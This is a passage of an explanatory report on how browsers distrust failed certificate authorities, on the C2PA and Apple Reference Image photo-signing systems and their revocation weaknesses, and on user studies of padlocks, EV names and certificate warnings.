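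Symantec was too big for that. At the start of 2015 it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found certificates in the public logs that Symantec's partners had issued without the domain owners' permission, and Google concluded that Symantec had not supervised those partners properly. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. In the meantime Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, and site owners had more than a year to find replacements.

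The most recent case began on 17 October 2026, when a researcher told Google that eMudhra, an Indian CA, had generated eight of its signing keys with too little randomness. Anyone could work out the private keys and forge a certificate for any website, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). The researcher proved this by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key. Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys the same day, Apple's devices on 19 October and Microsoft's software on 20 October (Jackson, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, 2026). Google did this in Chrome by sending browsers a short list of forbidden keys, which took effect without an update or a restart.

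eMudhra had won browser trust in 2018, MK recounts in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*. Five days after the report, its board decided to leave the web certificate business (eMudhra (2026)). Its first estimate was that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

Beyond the eight keys, Google removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates, which sit at the top of its certificate chains. In November it announced a cut-off for new certificates under the other root. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its remaining keys were safe. The cut-off is based on the date on the log's receipt, which a CA can't backdate.

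Other software was slower than browsers. Many programming tools keep their own copy of a trust list and never check for revoked certificates, so their makers had to release new versions. Jackson listed fixes for Go and a widely used Python package, but the fix for Node.js, which runs many web servers, was still pending.

### Why distrust worked on the web

Browser makers could act without the CA's consent because they control the software that checks every connection. They also had good evidence because the logs are public and CAs must answer questions in public. Removal did limited harm to honest site owners, since a customer of a failed CA can get another certificate elsewhere, often free and within minutes. The new certificate repairs the site completely because nobody needs to recheck past visits.

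Browsers' power to remove a certificate authority (CA) weakens as the CA grows. They removed DigiNotar within days but took well over a year to remove Symantec, although DigiNotar's failure was much worse. Still, every other CA could see from Symantec's removal that even the largest were not safe.

### The C2PA Trust List

C2PA's first list of accepted signers, which it calls an "internally maintained & unofficial list", determined which signers appeared as known on Verify, a public checking website. The official C2PA Trust List replaced it as part of the conformance programme, and C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's published certificate policy can now apply to join the Trust List.

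The list includes some of the web's CAs. SSL.com announced on 22 September 2025 that it had joined, in *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025), and DigiCert (2025), which bought Symantec's business, was also among the first. Google (2025) also describes itself as a C2PA certificate authority. Tauth Labs (2026), a New York company that sells authentication to financial firms and local governments, joined in January. A second list covers the authorities that issue trusted time-stamps.

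C2PA promises that a picture signed under the interim list while its certificate was valid will always count as valid "against the legacy trust model", but it wants checking software to distinguish such pictures from those signed under the official list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's own Verify tool still used the interim list when the group published its *Trust lists* page. Shanley warns that pictures signed outside the official list may not count as trusted in future tools, so an early adopter's picture could lose its trusted status even though nobody had altered it.

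C2PA's list also can't be used to identify which newsroom published a picture, because the certificates on it are used to verify products. IPTC keeps a separate list of verified news publishers, which includes Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Software has to load both lists to confirm the tool and the publisher.

Google sits on C2PA's steering committee, issues certificates, makes phones that need them and writes software that checks them. It has similar roles on the web, where it runs both a browser and a CA, but Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft decide for themselves which web CAs to trust and can drop one that Google keeps. C2PA makes one decision for all conforming software. That is simpler for camera makers, but if the coalition is slow to act against one of its own members, there is no second root programme to act first.

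### Withdrawing a signature

C2PA will more often have to deal with a faulty product than with a faulty CA. It had approved 54 products by May 2026. Suppose that each has a 1% chance in a given year of a flaw that lets someone sign fakes. The chance that at least one of them fails that year is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The 1% figure is invented, but even a small risk per product adds up, so the system needs a reliable way to withdraw trust from one product without withdrawing it from the others.

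A CA can revoke a certificate, and software can check for this in two ways. It can ask the CA's server about that one certificate, using OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol), or it can download a list of all revoked certificates and look for a match on the user's own device. An OCSP request reveals to the CA that somebody is looking at a picture signed with that certificate, and C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. But when software does check, the standard allows only OCSP, although Golaszewski and colleagues point out that downloaded lists are better for privacy. Chrome used such a list to block eMudhra's keys.

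Time-stamps keep a picture checkable after its certificate expires, and they are also meant to make most revocation checks unnecessary, since software can accept a picture signed before the CA revoked the certificate. That works when a camera maker retires a key or goes out of business. It fails when the product was flawed from the day it went on sale, because forgeries from that period have the same kind of time-stamp as honest pictures. The CA must then either revoke the certificate from the date the flaw was discovered, which leaves earlier forgeries valid, or revoke it from the beginning, which also invalidates the honest pictures. Revocation does less harm to a website, which can get a new certificate, than to a photographer, who can't retake old pictures.

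### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon ran into this problem in 2025. On 27 August it released software for the Z6 III with its first signing service, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the camera would sign a picture taken with a different camera that had no signing certificate. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service (PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025)). Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

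Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Later in September Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had loaded onto cameras, and that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Horshack's view that Nikon had done all it could.

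Nikon didn't control the tools that check signatures. Their code could look for revoked certificates but didn't by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's fakes. The fakes failed when he forced the check, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn it on by default. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, found months later that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on a fake as valid. Verifieddit, another conforming tool, reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

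In the eMudhra case, the four big root programmes needed three days to protect their users from keys that could impersonate any site, while a fake from a Nikon camera could still pass in a leading tool several months after Nikon withdrew its certificate. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* suggests that the damage was probably slight because so few people used the system. But the best time to find such a fault is also while there are few users, and heise online proposes that the member companies test each other's new camera software before release. Public logs would have helped little, because the certificates were genuine and Nikon had issued them properly. On the web, a site's owner can spot a false certificate that names the site, but the subject of a fake photograph has no such owner.

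### An outside security analysis

The revocation problem is one of several that Golaszewski and colleagues reported in April 2026 and revised in June. They examined version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, a selection of checking tools and an early version of the conformance programme. They also built a formal model of the exchange between the camera, the time-stamp authority and the checking software. A program then worked out every way the exchange could have gone, with or without an attacker, that was consistent with the checking software's side of it. The design has a flaw if the camera and the checking software can end up with different information about the same picture.

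The model showed that someone can replace a picture's time-stamp, because the time-stamp authority signs the camera's signature but nothing in the camera's signed data refers to the time-stamp. The tools then display the new date without any hint that it may not be the original. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the replacement should make pictures look newer, not older. That is still harmful, because recirculating old footage as new is one of the most common kinds of deception in a crisis.

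Golaszewski and colleagues also found that conforming tools gave contradictory verdicts on the same file, sometimes about whether AI had made it. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than that picture kept passing. A trusted time-stamp should prevent such failures, but signers don't have to include one. The conformance programme doesn't help much, because it sets no security requirements for checking tools.

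Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves neither of its stated goals, detecting changes to the manifest and detecting changes to the protected parts of the file, and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The first conclusion holds in the strict sense that security researchers use, since anyone with a stolen key can defeat both goals when software doesn't check for revocation. It doesn't mean that the signatures themselves are broken, since the researchers describe the underlying cryptography as battle tested. Their advice against relying on C2PA seems right for courts but too strict for newsrooms, where an editor can also call the photographer.

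C2PA's closest thing to a reply is in the standard itself. Version 2.3, from January 2026, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the others. Making the revocation check compulsory would be one of the easiest remaining suggestions to adopt, because the code already exists.

In August 2026 David Buchanan showed that someone could make Google's Pixel camera app sign a fake picture, even though the app conforms to the signing standard. This set off a long argument on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One side held that signatures remain useful because hardly anyone will bother to forge them. The other replied that a check that is right 99.9% of the time is worse than none, because people learn to believe it and will then believe the forgeries that matter most. Which side is right depends a good deal on revocation. If a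 forged picture loses its credential everywhere within days of discovery, people can reasonably learn to trust the check.

### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple, whose absence did most to keep ordinary photographs unsigned, announced its own system on 9 September 2026 (MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026)). Apple Reference Image doesn't use C2PA. It works only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only with the main camera. Apple (2026) and Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describe the steps:

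1. On the production line, each camera sensor generates its own private key, which never leaves the sensor. Apple certifies the matching public key and records which phone the sensor belongs to.
2. The owner switches on Reference mode. The sensor restarts in a state in which its own software can't alter the pixels.
3. The phone regularly collects a signed time-stamp from Apple, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest. This is the earliest time at which the photo could have been taken.
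4. When the owner takes a picture, the sensor signs the raw pixel data and the time-stamp before anything reaches the phone's operating system. A separate security chip signs details such as the zoom setting.
5. The phone collects another time-stamp, which sets the latest possible time. The signed bundle stays on the phone as what Apple calls a secure digital negative.
6. If the owner chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers designed so that even Apple can't see the data. The servers check the signatures and the pairing of sensor and phone, and do the minimum processing that makes the picture viewable.
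7. The servers sign the result with an Apple signature that is the same on every reference image. The owner can still edit the normal photo, and can show the reference image beside it.

The width of the time window depends on the phone's connection. If time-stamps arrived exactly every 15 minutes, the lower bound would on average fall seven and a half minutes before the picture. A photographer offline from Monday morning until Wednesday morning would get a two-day window for every picture taken in between. Apple can guarantee the window but can't narrow it afterwards.

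Apple can also revoke images. An AI model on its servers scores whether the raw data looks like something Apple's sensors could physically produce. If a series of pictures from one sensor drifts too far from that, Apple can revoke every image the sensor has taken, and it says this wouldn't expose the photographer. Nikon had to invalidate all its customers' certificates because of a flaw in one model's software. Apple's method would limit the harm to one phone's owner if the fault lay in that phone and not in the design.

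### Apple's objections to C2PA

Apple argues that C2PA systems sign too late. A modern phone processes a picture heavily before saving it, and a system that signs the finished file can't detect whether somebody fed false pixels into the phone or took over its operating system. Nikon's fault supports the general point, since the camera signed a picture that its sensor had not captured. Apple also says that a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can spoil the record without the viewer noticing. That is true, and C2PA likewise advises people to judge a file by its last signer. Apple avoids the chain by letting a viewer compare the edited picture directly with the reference image.

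Apple's other objections are weaker against the newest C2PA phones. Apple says the industry's approach can tie a picture to a device or a person, but Google designed the Pixel 10's single-use certificates to prevent that. Apple also criticises earlier systems for taking the time from the phone's operating system, but Lynch and Hanna report that the Pixel 10 has trusted time-stamps on the device. Apple claims to be the only company that meets its requirements for privacy, tampering and faithful images, which is more plausible for signing in the sensor than for privacy.

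Gregory works at the human rights group WITNESS, which began arguing for a "proof mode" on every camera more than a decade ago and raised the idea with Apple in about 2016. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, calls Apple's approach to capture the most reliable yet, and praises the separation of trust from identity and the ability to respond when something fails. Keeping the fraud model secret seems defensible to Gregory because publishing it would help attackers. But Apple doesn't say in its technical account whether the model checks for photographs of screens, as specialist camera apps have done for some time.

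Developers raised the same doubt and pointed out that the anonymity guarantee depends on Apple's cloud (InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026)). Signing in the sensor doesn't by itself solve the problem of photographed screens.

Apple's design also does little to satisfy the signing test. The owner has to buy one of two expensive models, switch on a mode before taking the picture, and later choose to develop it. A photographer covering a protest might do all this, but somebody who happens to film an accident probably won't. An opt-in mode wouldn't by itself meet California's 2028 rule, which requires a record by default.

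### Several trust systems

Netscape and Microsoft had rival protocols for encrypting web traffic in the mid-1990s. In 1999, long before most sites encrypted anything, the Internet Engineering Task Force published TLS, the common successor that HTTPS uses today. Media signing is at a similar stage, but it has more rival systems, and they certify different things.

| System | What it vouches for | Who decides which signers count | Who can check |
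|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | The connection to a domain | Mainly Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google, separately | Any browser |
| C2PA | The product that signed a file's record | C2PA | Any software |
| IPTC's list | The news publisher | IPTC | Any software that loads the list |
| Apple Reference Image | What an iPhone's sensor captured | Apple | Apple's Photos app, with other viewers promised |
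| SynthID | That a participating AI tool made or edited the file | Google and its partners | Services with access to the detector |

Having several systems needn't be fatal. Let s_j be the share of pictures that system j signs, and c_j the share of viewers whose software can check it. If every signature survives and each picture uses one system, the share of views in which software verifies a picture is

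Σ s_j c_j

If one system signs 80% of pictures and 80% of viewers can check its signatures, viewers can check a picture's signature in 64% of views. If two systems each sign 40% of pictures, and 40% of viewers have software that reads only the first while another 40% have software that reads only the second, the share falls to 32%. It returns to 64% if the same 80% of viewers have software that reads both. Camera makers can therefore use different formats without much harm, as long as browsers and social networks support all of them. Indicator's tests are discouraging on this point, because platforms were already missing files because of differences between versions of one standard.

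Apple could make this easier by publishing what other companies need to check its signatures and revocations. An editing program could then verify a reference image and record the result in a C2PA manifest, so websites would only have to read one format. Nothing in Apple's design seems to prevent this.

Apple can police individual sensors better than C2PA can police cameras, but nobody is in a position to police Apple the way Google policed Symantec. When Symantec failed, site owners moved to other CAs, and browser makers could wait until most had done so. An iPhone owner can't get a reference image signed by anybody else, and since all reference images carry the same Apple signature, an outside company has to accept or reject them all. Rejecting them would punish every honest owner of the phone.

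Having several signing systems also makes a missing signature harder to interpret. Software that finds no Content Credentials in a photograph can't rule out that the photographer has an undeveloped Apple reference image of the same scene on a phone. Browsers don't face this ambiguity, because a site that doesn't answer over HTTPS almost certainly has no other way to prove its identity.

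## Whether people notice and understand web security indicators

After checking a site's certificate, a browser can inform the user in two ways. It can show a small mark beside the address, such as a padlock, a company name or the words "Not secure", or it can cover the page with a warning that the user must respond to. In studies since the early 2000s, people mostly missed or misread the marks, but the full-page warnings changed what many of them did.

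### Twenty-two people and a bank with two v's

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 university staff and students 19 websites in random order. Seven were genuine and 12 were imitations of the kind that phishing emails link to. Participants judged whether each site was real, rated their confidence and explained their reasoning.

On average, the 22 participants correctly identified 11.6 of the 19 sites as real or fake, compared with 9.5 expected from random guessing. They misjudged the 12 imitations 47% of the time on average. The most convincing one copied the Bank of the West home page at www.bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w, and fooled 20 participants. One of them was a customer of the bank with expert security knowledge who checked all the browser's security indicators. Two participants gave the page's animated bear as a reason to trust it,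 because they thought the bear would take a lot of effort to copy.

Five people looked only at the page's contents and never at the browser's own cues, and they got the five lowest scores. Fifteen said they never paid attention to the padlock. Some gave more weight to a picture of a padlock inside the page, which any forger can put there, than to the one the browser displayed.

At the end of the study, participants visited a site whose certificate no trusted CA had signed. Firefox showed a small warning box with "accept" already selected, and 15 people clicked "OK" without reading it. Only one could say afterwards what he had agreed to.

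The study had only 22 participants, and they knew that they were looking for fakes. Dhamija and colleagues argue that people who aren't on their guard would do worse. That is probably true of spotting imitations, but suspicion also caused mistakes. Seventeen participants rejected a genuine page from the broker E*Trade that had a plain design for mobile phones and an unfamiliar address.

### Removing the padlock in front of bank customers

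A better test would watch people who had something to lose and didn't know that the study was about security. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) came close to that. The researchers paid 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University $25 each to look up things like the date of their last statement. Of these, 28 used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and the researchers told 20 of them that the doctor cared about keeping the password safe.

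A program on the laptop made the connection look insecure while secretly keeping it encrypted. Each time participants logged in, it showed them a stronger sign of an attack.

1. It removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser window. All 63 people whose behaviour the team could verify entered their passwords, including 27 who were using their own accounts.
2. It also removed a picture that customers had chosen in advance and that the bank told them to look for before logging in. A notice, with a spelling mistake in it, said that the picture feature was being upgraded. Of 60 people, 58 entered their passwords.
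3. It replaced the login page with a full-page warning copied from Internet Explorer 7, which was then new. Of 57 people, 30 entered their passwords anyway. Among those using their own accounts, it was 8 of 22.

None of the 27 people with their own accounts at stake reacted to the missing padlock, but a sample that small can't rule out that some customers would. If a share x of all such customers would react, the chance of seeing no reaction among 27 is (1 − x)^27, which falls to 5% when x is about 10.5%. So perhaps as many as one customer in ten would have noticed and stopped, and the rest would still have given an attacker their password.

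The three clues always came in the same order, so some participants may already have been suspicious when they reached the warning page. The bank had also taught its customers to look for the picture, which may have distracted them from the padlock. One participant, reassured by the correct picture, ignored the warning page and entered a password, even though an attacker between the customer and the bank could have fetched that picture and passed it on.

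The study also measured how role-playing affects experimental results. Of the participants playing a role, 63% entered the password after the warning page, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. Telling participants that their character cared about security had no measurable effect.

### Warnings in the laboratory

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) focused on certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity. Fewer than half of the 409 people in their online survey said they would continue past a warning, and fewer than half could explain one accurately. One respondent thought the danger didn't matter because they used a Mac, as if the warning were about viruses.

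In the laboratory, 100 participants looked up information on their bank's website and on a university library's, and saw a warning on each site. On the bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued, far more than the survey answers suggested. Firefox 3's warning was more elaborate and took several steps to dismiss, and 55% of its users continued. On the library's site, 95% continued with Firefox 2, 100% with Internet Explorer 7 and 60% with Firefox 3. The 100 participants were divided among five warning designs, so each person accounted for about five percentage points and small differences mean little.

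Firefox 3 did better partly because some participants couldn't work out how to get past its warning and asked to switch to another browser. Sunshine and colleagues also tested two warnings of their own design, which did better than the existing ones, though many people still continued past them. They concluded that browsers should rely less on warnings by blocking unsafe connections outright and not warning about harmless ones.

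Others doubted that laboratories could measure this. Patrick's *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007) responded to the bank study soon after its release, and researchers cite it for the objection that people in an experiment concentrate on finishing the task they were given. When another team repeated the *Crying Wolf* experiment with a more representative sample, 80% of Firefox users and 72% of Internet Explorer users continued to their bank. More than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to complete the task.

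### Twenty-five million real warnings

Browser makers could study behavior outside the laboratory by recording what their users did. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) collected data on about 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed in May and June 2013 to people who shared usage statistics. The table gives the percentage of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
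|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site is a suspected phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two warnings came from Google's list of dangerous sites, which very rarely includes a harmless one. Nearly everyone who continued past them was therefore taking a real risk, but most people turned back. Responses to certificate warnings are harder to judge, because many of these warnings come from honest sites with badly configured servers, and the data couldn't separate those from attacks.

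Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt found several reasons that had little to do with how careful people were. One was that Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose somebody turns back from one misconfigured site but visits a second one nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine in ten (90%), although the person behaved the same way in both browsers.

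Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on certain important sites, including Google's own, PayPal and Twitter. About 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings could not be bypassed, compared with 1% of Firefox's. People are probably most careful on those sites, so leaving them out of the count made Chrome's users look more reckless. This could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The sample sizes also differ greatly, since Firefox's figure comes from about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions and Chrome's from nearly 17 million.

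Some people seemed to think about what the warnings said. Chrome users continued past 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57% of warnings about an expired certificate. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before, so the warning may be more surprising. But half of all decisions on Chrome's certificate warnings took 2.1 seconds or less, which leaves little time for reasoning.

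### Changing the design of a warning

Google then set out to improve Chrome's certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back. (SSL is an older name for the encryption used in HTTPS.) The old text mentioned certificates, issuers and the computer's operating system. The new text was headed "Your connection is not private" and said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. It required about seven years of schooling to read, down from about eleven.

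In a survey with 7,537 responses, the new warning text explained the danger only slightly better than the old text. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might put malicious software on the computer or let a hacker read the email. With the old text, 37.7% correctly chose the hacker reading the email, and with the new text 49.2% did, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the example was a bank's site, about two-thirds thought that everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

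The new design, which made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", worked much better than the new wording. For a month in 2014, Google showed four versions of the warning at random to some users of pre-release Chrome, and recorded more than 4,000 warnings for each version.

| Text | Design | Warnings after which users turned back |
|---|---|---|
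| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, on a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, on a yellow background | 53.3% |

Rewriting the warning's text raised the share of users who turned back by 1.2 percentage points, and changing its design raised it by another 26.2. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so it's unlikely that people were only reacting to something new. Users who shared their statistics saw 20.2 million of these warnings in the first four weeks or so, so the extra 25 points amount to about five million more decisions to turn back.

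Most of those people probably understood the danger no better than before, which disappointed Felt and colleagues. They also worried that some users had turned back only because they couldn't find the hidden link, or had opened the site in a different browser. They watched Chrome's help pages for such complaints and saw none. They couldn't say how many of the warnings were false alarms, and some of the abandoned visits must have been harmless.

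### What the padlock seemed to promise

A mark in the address bar works only if people notice and understand it, because it doesn't present a choice that could steer them. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked 1,329 Chrome users what the symbol beside the address meant, just after they had visited a page that displayed it. Most had at least a basic understanding of the green padlock, but many didn't recognise the blank sheet of paper that Chrome then used for plain HTTP.

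These people were unusually well informed. They were mostly young men who had volunteered by installing an add-on, often after reading about it on technology news sites. The public presumably understood less. The team then tested 40 icons and seven short phrases on thousands of people, and Chrome 53 adopted three of the resulting designs.

Earlier evidence on whether people look at the padlock is less clear than the reviews make it seem. Two Google papers cite the same eye-tracking experiment for opposite findings. Akhawe and Felt write that none of its 16 participants looked at the lock when asked to browse normally, while Felt and colleagues write that most looked at it during common online tasks. The accounts probably differ because the experimenters later asked the participants to pay attention to security. People can find the padlock when reminded to look for it, but they won't get that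 reminder from an attacker.

Those who did notice the padlock often took it to mean that the site was safe. This is an easy mistake, because a padlock suggests that the site itself is secure, whereas HTTPS protects data on its way there. The mistake did little harm while certificates cost money and took effort to get, because typical phishing sites didn't use them. By 2016, Felt and colleagues no longer considered HTTPS a useful way to spot phishing, since malicious sites often had it too. In the first quarter of 2021, 82.7% of phishing sites used certificates, according to the security company PhishLabs.

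The old advice to look for the padlock had by then become almost useless against phishing. If 95% of visits to honest sites and 83% of visits to phishing sites show a padlock, seeing one multiplies the odds that a site is fake by 0.83/0.95, or about 0.87. Odds of 1 in 100 would fall only to about 1 in 115.

Free certificates brought this about, but they also made connections private for visitors to millions of honest sites, so it shouldn't be counted as their failure. The problem was that people had taken the padlock as a judgement about the site's owner, which most sites' certificates never contained.

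### Company names in the address bar

Before issuing an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which identifies a site's owner, the CA checks that the company legally exists. This can take days or weeks, and the certificate costs more than an ordinary one. For years, browsers displayed the company's name beside the address of sites with EV certificates. The idea was that customers would notice the name was missing from an imitation of their bank's site.

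*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether hiding the owner's name on extended validation (EV) sites changed how people used them. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome showed only a padlock on these sites to 1% of users of its standard version and kept the name for another 1%. Each group included millions of people. The researchers compared how long the two groups stayed on pages, how often they left, and how often they filled in forms, used saved card details or downloaded files.

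Most of these measures didn't change. People who could see the company name clicked on it more often, which opened a panel with details about the site. On one of the 20 biggest EV sites, hiding the name slightly reduced page visits. The team also surveyed more than 1,800 people in the United States and Britain and found no sign that the name made them more comfortable about logging in. A further survey of over 1,000 people tested different ways of displaying the address. None of the 14 variations of names and addresses significantly improved people's understanding.

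Everyone in the field experiment was on a genuine site, often one they knew, so they had other good reasons to trust it. The experiment imitated an attack in which a fake site looks perfect except for the missing name. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a missing name might help more beside an obviously wrong address, by prompting the user to look again, and that they couldn't detect subtler caution, such as typing a throwaway password. But the name was supposed to help when nothing else looked wrong, and it seems to have failed in that case.

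The displayed name could also mislead people who did read it. The budgeting site Mint showed the name of its owner, Intuit, which many customers may not have recognised. Researchers had shown that someone could legally register a company with a misleading name and get an EV certificate for it.

In August 2019, Chrome and Firefox both announced that they would stop showing company names in the address bar (Hunt, *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong*). Firefox moved the name into a panel that users could open. In Mozilla's announcement, *Intent to Ship*, Hofmann (2019) cited "serious doubts whether users notice the absence of positive security indicators".

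This is the closest the web has come to what Content Credentials are meant to do. A manifest signed by a newspaper also puts a verified name beside something a person is looking at, in the hope that the person will read it and notice when it is missing. Readers may care more about the source of a news picture than about the legal name of a shop, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that a name in the corner of a picture will change much by itself.

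### The end of the padlock

After the company names had gone, Google studied the padlock itself. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people and found that 89% had some misconception about what the padlock meant. When asked to judge whether a site was trustworthy, only 23 to 44% of people mentioned the padlock. According to von Zezschwitz's (2022) summary, those who did said a missing padlock would put them off an online purchase.

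That last answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerned an imaginary purchase, while the bank customers at Harvard typed in their real passwords with no padlock on the screen. If it is accurate, though, the problem is worse, because people were relying on a padlock that most phishing sites also had.

In September 2023, Chrome 117 replaced the padlock on computers with a neutral icon of two sliders, which opens the site's settings. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock had done nothing, Google removed it. Google said that HTTPS had become normal, that nearly all phishing sites used it, and that people mistook the padlock for a sign of trustworthiness. Chrome kept the "Not secure" label for HTTP.

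Google had been moving toward this for years, and the slides for Thompson and colleagues' 2019 paper showed HTTPS pages "eventually" carrying no mark at all. The slides illustrated the reasoning with two dashboard lights, one reading "check engine" and the other "engine OK". Cars have only the first, because drivers need to know about a fault and would soon stop noticing a light that was always on. But in a browser, the absence of a warning can mean that a connection is secure only because HTTPS is nearly universal and the browser checks every connection.

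### Laboratories, old browsers and trained users

Most of the pessimistic results came from small laboratory experiments, and field data show that some were too pessimistic. In the laboratory, 55 to 80% of people continued past Firefox's certificate warnings, while the field rate for a similar warning was 33%. Role-playing and feeling safe in a university room would make participants more likely to continue. But Chrome's field rate was 70%, as high as many laboratory rates, so the setting doesn't explain everything. The field data fit better with the view that the design of the warning matters a great deal.

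Laboratory studies probably overstated how much people notice the padlock and similar marks. Dhamija's participants were told to look for fakes, and most still ignored the browser's marks. The company-name experiment found much the same among millions of people who didn't know they were taking part.

The early studies of warnings can fairly be criticised as dated, since browser makers have replaced nearly all of the designs they tested, partly because of the studies. Dhamija's participants dismissed a small box with "accept" already selected, which has little in common with Chrome's 2014 warning page. Age matters less for studies of passive marks such as the padlock. The padlock moved from the bottom corner of the window to the address bar, changed colour, and gained and lost a label, yet most people in the 2022 survey still misunderstood it.

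Akhawe and Felt found hints that technically skilled people ignore warnings more often. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, continued past several kinds of warning more often than other people. In Firefox, they continued past 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. Technical skill may make people confident that they can handle the risk, though using Linux gives no protection against a fake login page. Training may not help much either. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month trial with over 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation. Staff who received training failed simulated phishing tests only slightly less often than staff who didn't. The trial concerned email, but it suggests that training would do little for people who overlook web security indicators.

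Ignoring a warning can also be sensible, because someone who has seen ten certificate warnings on honest sites has learned that they are often false alarms. Akhawe and Felt found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, which is an argument for showing few of them. Chrome's 2026 warning about HTTP sites follows this advice, and most desktop users don't see it in a given week.

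### Protection that needs no attention

HTTPS never depended much on people reading security indicators. During an ordinary visit, the browser checks the certificate and encrypts the traffic automatically, so someone who has never noticed a padlock gets the same protection from eavesdroppers as a security researcher. Users' attention matters only when something goes wrong, and browser makers have steadily reduced the number of cases in which it matters.

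A simple formula shows how much the software's own decisions contribute. Let b be the share of failed checks in which the browser refuses to connect and h the share of the remaining warnings that people heed. The share of failed checks that end safely is

b + (1 − b) × h

In Chrome's 2013 figures, the browser blocked 20% of cases outright (b) and people heeded about 30% of the remaining warnings (h), so 44% of cases were stopped. The new design raised h to 62%, which would stop 70% of cases if b stayed the same. A passive mark blocks nothing, and nobody in the bank experiment heeded the missing padlock. A browser that blocked every case would protect even people who ignore all warnings.

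The 2007 attack on the bank's customers worked because the browser accepted plain HTTP when the bank should have been using HTTPS, and left the customers to spot the difference. All 27 missed it. Browser makers responded by having the browser do this check for many sites. Today the preload list would rule out plain HTTP for such a bank, and Chrome would ask the user before opening an unlisted site over plain HTTP.

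This works only for things that software can verify. A thief who controls bankofthevvest.com can get a valid certificate for it, so browsers rely on lists of known dangerous addresses to catch such sites. These lists are good but always slightly out of date. People must still judge for themselves whom to trust, and they did badly at that in every experiment where a small mark was their only help.

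Media credentials rely mostly on the viewer's judgement. Software can verify a manifest as reliably as a browser verifies a certificate, but it then has no obvious action to take on the viewer's behalf. A browser can refuse a connection that fails its check because an honest site can fix the fault. An app that refused to show unsigned photographs would hide nearly all the genuine ones. Even when a manifest is valid, the viewer still has to notice the mark, open it, recognise the signer and decide how much to trust the signature.

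An insurer or a newspaper's picture desk could set up software that acts on credentials without anyone having to notice them. People scrolling through a social network have no such software unless the network builds it.

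## How people respond to provenance labels

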